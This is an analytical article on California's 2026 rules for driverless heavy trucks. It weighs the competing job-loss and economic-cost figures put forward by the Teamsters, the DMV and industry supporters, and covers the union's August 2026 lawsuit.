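Kodiak still had safety drivers aboard its trucks on highways at the start of December, but it planned to begin driverless runs for IKEA on Interstate 45 before the end of the year. Kodiak AI (2026) announced in August that it had received a California permit to test trucks with a driver aboard. Waschik's fast-adoption scenario for California has driverless trucks in service from 2021, though he called that start date unrealistic at the time.

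Even if Aurora meets its target, the two companies will have fewer than 250 driverless trucks, or about 0.04 percent of the roughly 587,000 long-haul trucks in the 2021 study. Some other driverless services run routes too short to count as long-haul, such as the 7.4-mile route in Arkansas that Gatik began driving for Walmart in 2021.

Production could grow quickly. Roush, which builds the Aurora-equipped trucks, aimed to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Hirschbach, a large carrier, plans to add 500 of them in 2027 and 2028.

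If carriers replace a ninth of the long-haul fleet each year, they buy about 65,000 trucks, so 1,000 driverless trucks would be about 1.5 percent of annual purchases. Not counting fleet growth, the slow path requires about 12,000 driverless trucks a year by Year 10, and the fast path nearly 50,000. If Year 1 was 2025, it is too early to tell which path the industry is on. But if Year 1 was 2021, as Taylor and Waschik assumed, the industry can no longer follow the fast path, which would make 24 percent of the fleet driverless by 2027.

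Viscelli's timetable had several thousand driverless trucks on the road by about 2028. Aurora would have about 2,200 by the end of 2028 if it meets its 2026 target and Roush then builds 1,000 trucks a year. The industry could still come close to Viscelli's forecast, but Aurora's numbers are still plans, and Paxton calls the self-driving truck "often-delayed".

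## How did the Teamsters and their opponents use the numbers?

Much of the Teamsters' campaign has taken place in California. Until April 2026, it was the only state that explicitly banned self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to the *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which writes the state's rules for self-driving vehicles. Developers took their heavy trucks to states such as Texas and Arizona instead. Most of the job figures in the California dispute are far larger than the studies would suggest for one state.

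### Three bills and two vetoes

In 2023, the Teamsters backed AB 316, a bill to require every self-driving vehicle above that weight to carry a human safety operator, a trained person who can take over. The union argued that hundreds of thousands of jobs were at stake. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Labor Federation, put the loss at a quarter of a million jobs in the state. Her figure is 85 percent of Viscelli's total for the whole country, and it exceeds the number of employed semi-truck drivers the Teamsters later counted in California, about 200,000.

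Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that existing law already gave the state enough authority over heavy self-driving vehicles. He also told the state's labor agency to recommend ways to reduce the harm to employment.

The California Legislature's 2024 bill, AB 2286, would again have required an operator. It would also have made the DMV report on whether to keep that requirement and, in preparing the report, consult the labor agency on "worker displacement and shortcomings in retraining opportunities." Newsom vetoed this bill too.

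The figures for AB 33, the 2025 bill, were even further apart. In a draft of the bill, the California Legislature found that self-driving delivery vehicles threatened the livelihoods of "thousands of Californians." A legislative analysis mentioned up to 3 million transportation-related jobs. The country has only about 2.1 million employed heavy-truck drivers, so the larger figure, like the early estimates in the millions, must include many people who drive something else. No law requiring an operator was in force when the DMV lifted its ban the next year.

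### What the April 2026 rules allow

The DMV adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026. A developer must test its trucks with a driver aboard and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles. Under the 2025 proposal, up to 400,000 of those miles could come from other states. That would leave 100,000 miles to drive in California, less than an ordinary long-haul truck covers in a year. The proposal also let developers charge for freight they carried during tests.

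Some kinds of trucking remain off limits to driverless trucks. The California DMV's proposal excluded household movers, oversize loads, hazardous materials and bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement. It also kept driverless trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road was on the shortest route to a freeway from places such as warehouses or transfer hubs. The DMV loosened the road rule in the final version. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that trucks may use such roads on any direct route between non-residential facilities, whether or not the route includes a freeway.

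### What does the $5.8 million cover?

A California agency must prepare a full economic study, called a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, for any major regulation. A regulation is major if its economic impact on businesses and individuals exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period, up to a year after it is fully in effect. The DMV estimated the cost to companies at $5.8 million in the first year and did not prepare the study.

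The estimate covers only the cost of reporting data to the DMV:

37 permit holders × 1,500 hours × $105.21 an hour = $5.8 million.

The hours consist of 500 to set up a reporting system and 1,000 to review and send the reports. Most of this has nothing to do with trucks. Thirty-one companies already had permits to test self-driving vehicles in California while heavy vehicles were still banned, so they probably account for most of the 37. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, objected that its costs alone would exceed the statewide figure. The DMV replied that Waymo had given no details of the workload. Even if reporting cost several times the statewide figure, it would still be below $50 million.

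The DMV expected reporting to cost $6.8 million a year once the new rules were established. Without the setup hours, 37 companies would spend only about $3.9 million a year at the same hourly rate. If the other assumptions stayed the same, $6.8 million would cover about 65 companies. The department therefore seems to have expected the industry to grow when it estimated reporting costs, even though it called any estimate of the long-term effects of heavy self-driving vehicles "highly speculative."

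The DMV may also have considered too short a period. It counts the rules as fully implemented after the first 12-month cycle of processing applications, and the legal definition runs to 12 months after full implementation. That would seem to include a second year, but the department considered only the first. The second year matters because some companies might finish both testing stages in it, while few could do so in the first.

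### Did the DMV show that no jobs would go?

The DMV wrote in its 2025 notice that the rules were "unlikely to eliminate jobs in California" and might create some. The union said the department had claimed that not a single job would be lost, which is stronger than the notice's wording.

The DMV is probably right about the first year. Trucks that are still testing with a driver aboard replace few people, and the department pointed out that testing in a new place always begins that way. But its statement about jobs had no time limit, and the department had no evidence for a longer period. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists eight documents the department relied on. They cover subjects such as hard braking, technical definitions and dealing with first responders, and none is a study of the labor market.

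Waschik's California study would have given the DMV some support, since he expected no layoffs in the state and a small gain in total employment. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which hosts the study on its website, took part in the consultation and supported the rules, but the study is not on the department's list. Although the study has weaknesses, it would have been better than no evidence.

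In early 2026, the Teamsters, the Service Employees International Union and other labor groups raised the issue again, asking the DMV to withdraw the rules and start over with a full study of jobs and wages. The DMV answered that the rules fell short of the $50 million threshold. When Joseph Augusto, a member of the public, asked it to consider the effect on gig drivers, the DMV replied that its rules already dealt with his concerns. Its reply described traffic law, safety reports and permit suspensions but did not mention employment.

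A department can reasonably decline to estimate how many drivers will lose work over 20 years if it considers the long-term effects too speculative, but it can't also use its own statement as evidence that the jobs are safe.

### The union's $288 million

Teamsters California sued the DMV and other state agencies in Alameda County on August 5, 2026. It asked the court to set aside the rules, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare them a major regulation that requires the full study. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, and almost $576 million with indirect costs. The total is twice the direct cost, so the union assumes each dollar spent directly leads to another dollar of activity elsewhere.

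The union argues that developers will invest hundreds of millions of dollars in buildings, self-driving trucks, test drivers and service technicians, and that the DMV should have counted this money. These figures do not estimate drivers' losses, and some of the money would pay for new jobs. The threshold for a major regulation covers benefits as well as costs, as the Teamsters noted in their press release, so the union can argue that the rules meet it without showing that any driver will be laid off.

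Investment could plausibly reach $50 million while developers are still testing, but lost wages are very unlikely to. If a driver earns $50,000 a year, 1,000 drivers would have to lose a full year's pay. Even if the union's direct figure were five times too high, the correct amount would still exceed the threshold.

The DMV argues that such spending depends on the technology and on companies' plans, which are outside its control. This is a fair point about timing, since nobody can say exactly when a developer will expand. But the department also predicted a positive economic impact as more companies entered the state. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) described the rules as "opening the California market" to larger vehicles. It is hard to see why the DMV's estimate should leave out investment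 that the department presents as a benefit. It is for the court to decide whether the law requires the department to count it.

### 200,000 drivers is a headcount

In its complaint, the union argues that driverless trucks could in time "wipe out the jobs" of over 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California. That number is the size of the whole workforce, so it is a forecast of losses only if driverless trucks replace every one of those drivers. The union gives no date and doesn't estimate what share of the work a driverless truck could do.

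The 200,000 figure is plausible as a count of truck drivers in California. It is a little under 10 percent of the federal count of employed heavy-truck drivers nationwide, and California has between 11 and 12 percent of the U.S. population.

The union adds a similar number of self-employed drivers, for a total of 400,000 or more. This addition is doubtful because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2024 imply only about 156,000 self-employed heavy-truck drivers nationwide. The bureau generally treats people who own an incorporated business as its employees, so its self-employed count misses some owner-operators. The union may also be counting people who drive smaller commercial vehicles. But its figure would still give a state with a tenth of the country's employed drivers more self-employed drivers than the bureau finds in the whole country.

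Some coverage made the claim stronger. Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* carried a subheading saying that the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work. NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026), a trade group's summary, described the jobs of the 200,000 employed drivers as "union driver jobs." DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, also wrote that hundreds of thousands of union jobs were under threat. Teamsters California represents just over 250,000 people in several industries, so four-fifths of them would have to be semi-truck drivers for 200,000 of the threatened jobs to be union jobs. Viscelli found few union members in truckload, the largest part of long-haul trucking.

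The union's press release gives no job total. Neither the release nor the passages of the complaint that Riquelmy and Engadget quote cite a study. There is no reason to assume that the union took its number from Viscelli, whose estimate of 294,000 covers the whole country and only some kinds of freight.

### How many California jobs might be at risk?

The 2021 federal study offers a rough way to turn the headcount into jobs at risk. Long-haul drivers made up 29.36 percent of the heavy-truck drivers in that study, and its authors assumed that driverless trucks could replace at most 81.4 percent of them. If California has the same mix of work as the country, the results are:

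| | Employed drivers only | With the union's self-employed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Long-haul drivers | about 59,000 | about 117,000 |
| Jobs driverless trucks could replace | about 48,000 | about 96,000 |

The first column is more reliable because there are doubts about the self-employed total. It shows about a quarter of employed drivers' jobs at risk. California's real share could be higher or lower than the national one, because its busy seaports generate many short trips, but the state is also large enough for a truck to drive more than 200 miles without leaving it.

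Carriers could eliminate 48,000 driving jobs with far fewer layoffs, because some drivers would leave the occupation anyway. Suppose carriers cut the jobs in equal steps over ten years, freight did not grow, and 10.5 percent of the remaining drivers left the occupation each year. For the first three years, departures would exceed the cuts and carriers would still hire. Layoffs would begin in the fourth year and total about 11,400 by the tenth. If carriers cut the same 48,000 jobs over 20 years, layoffs would total only about 2,500.

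### Could the union defend a larger number?

The union could reply, with some evidence, that driverless trucks won't be limited to highways. The final rules allow direct trips between facilities without any freeway driving, and Gatik, which sent three speakers to the DMV's June 2025 hearing, already runs short routes between fixed points in other states. If such services spread, drivers whom the federal study counts as short-haul would be at risk too.

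The union could also fairly object that the 2021 study left out self-employed drivers. The study excluded them only because of gaps in the data, which doesn't suggest that their jobs would be safe.

Still, job losses would reach 200,000 only if nearly all local driving were automated too, and many of the people Viscelli interviewed expected that to take much longer. The rules also exclude some of the work. The union's number is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many employed drivers could be affected, with no timetable.

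### The developers' side

Supporters of driverless trucks can misuse figures too. Any industry group that presents the 2021 study's average of 35,100 extra jobs as new jobs each year is counting many of the same jobs repeatedly. The same mistake would turn Waschik's gain of 2,394 jobs for California into almost 72,000 over 30 years. His actual figure is small compared with the 48,000 driving jobs in the illustration, and the new jobs might not go to former drivers.

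Another common argument is that carriers can't find enough drivers, so driverless trucks would only fill vacant jobs. This has some merit for the early years, when carriers could automate some positions just by hiring less. But a shortage depends on how well carriers pay and treat drivers. The argument is weakest for the union's own members at less-than-truckload carriers, where turnover is low.

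A temporary shortage also can't account for losses as large as those in the federal study's fast scenario, where about two-thirds of the original long-haul jobs disappear.

Some opponents of the suit rely less on job estimates. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the union has a history of adapting to new technology but has now turned "obstructionist." That history doesn't show how many drivers autonomous trucks would replace.

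### What happens to the rules now?

The lawsuit did not stop the DMV from issuing permits. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits for heavy trucks within days. The case appears undecided as of early December 2026.

The rules may also depend on the next governor, who takes office in January 2027. Xavier Becerra, whom Engadget described in August as the likely winner, promised during the campaign to reverse them. In March, after pressure from unions, he had written that "trucks still need drivers." Repealing the rules would normally take another formal rulemaking, in which the DMV would again have to assess the effect on jobs. If the union wins in court first, the DMV would have to prepare the full study before it could adopt the rules again.
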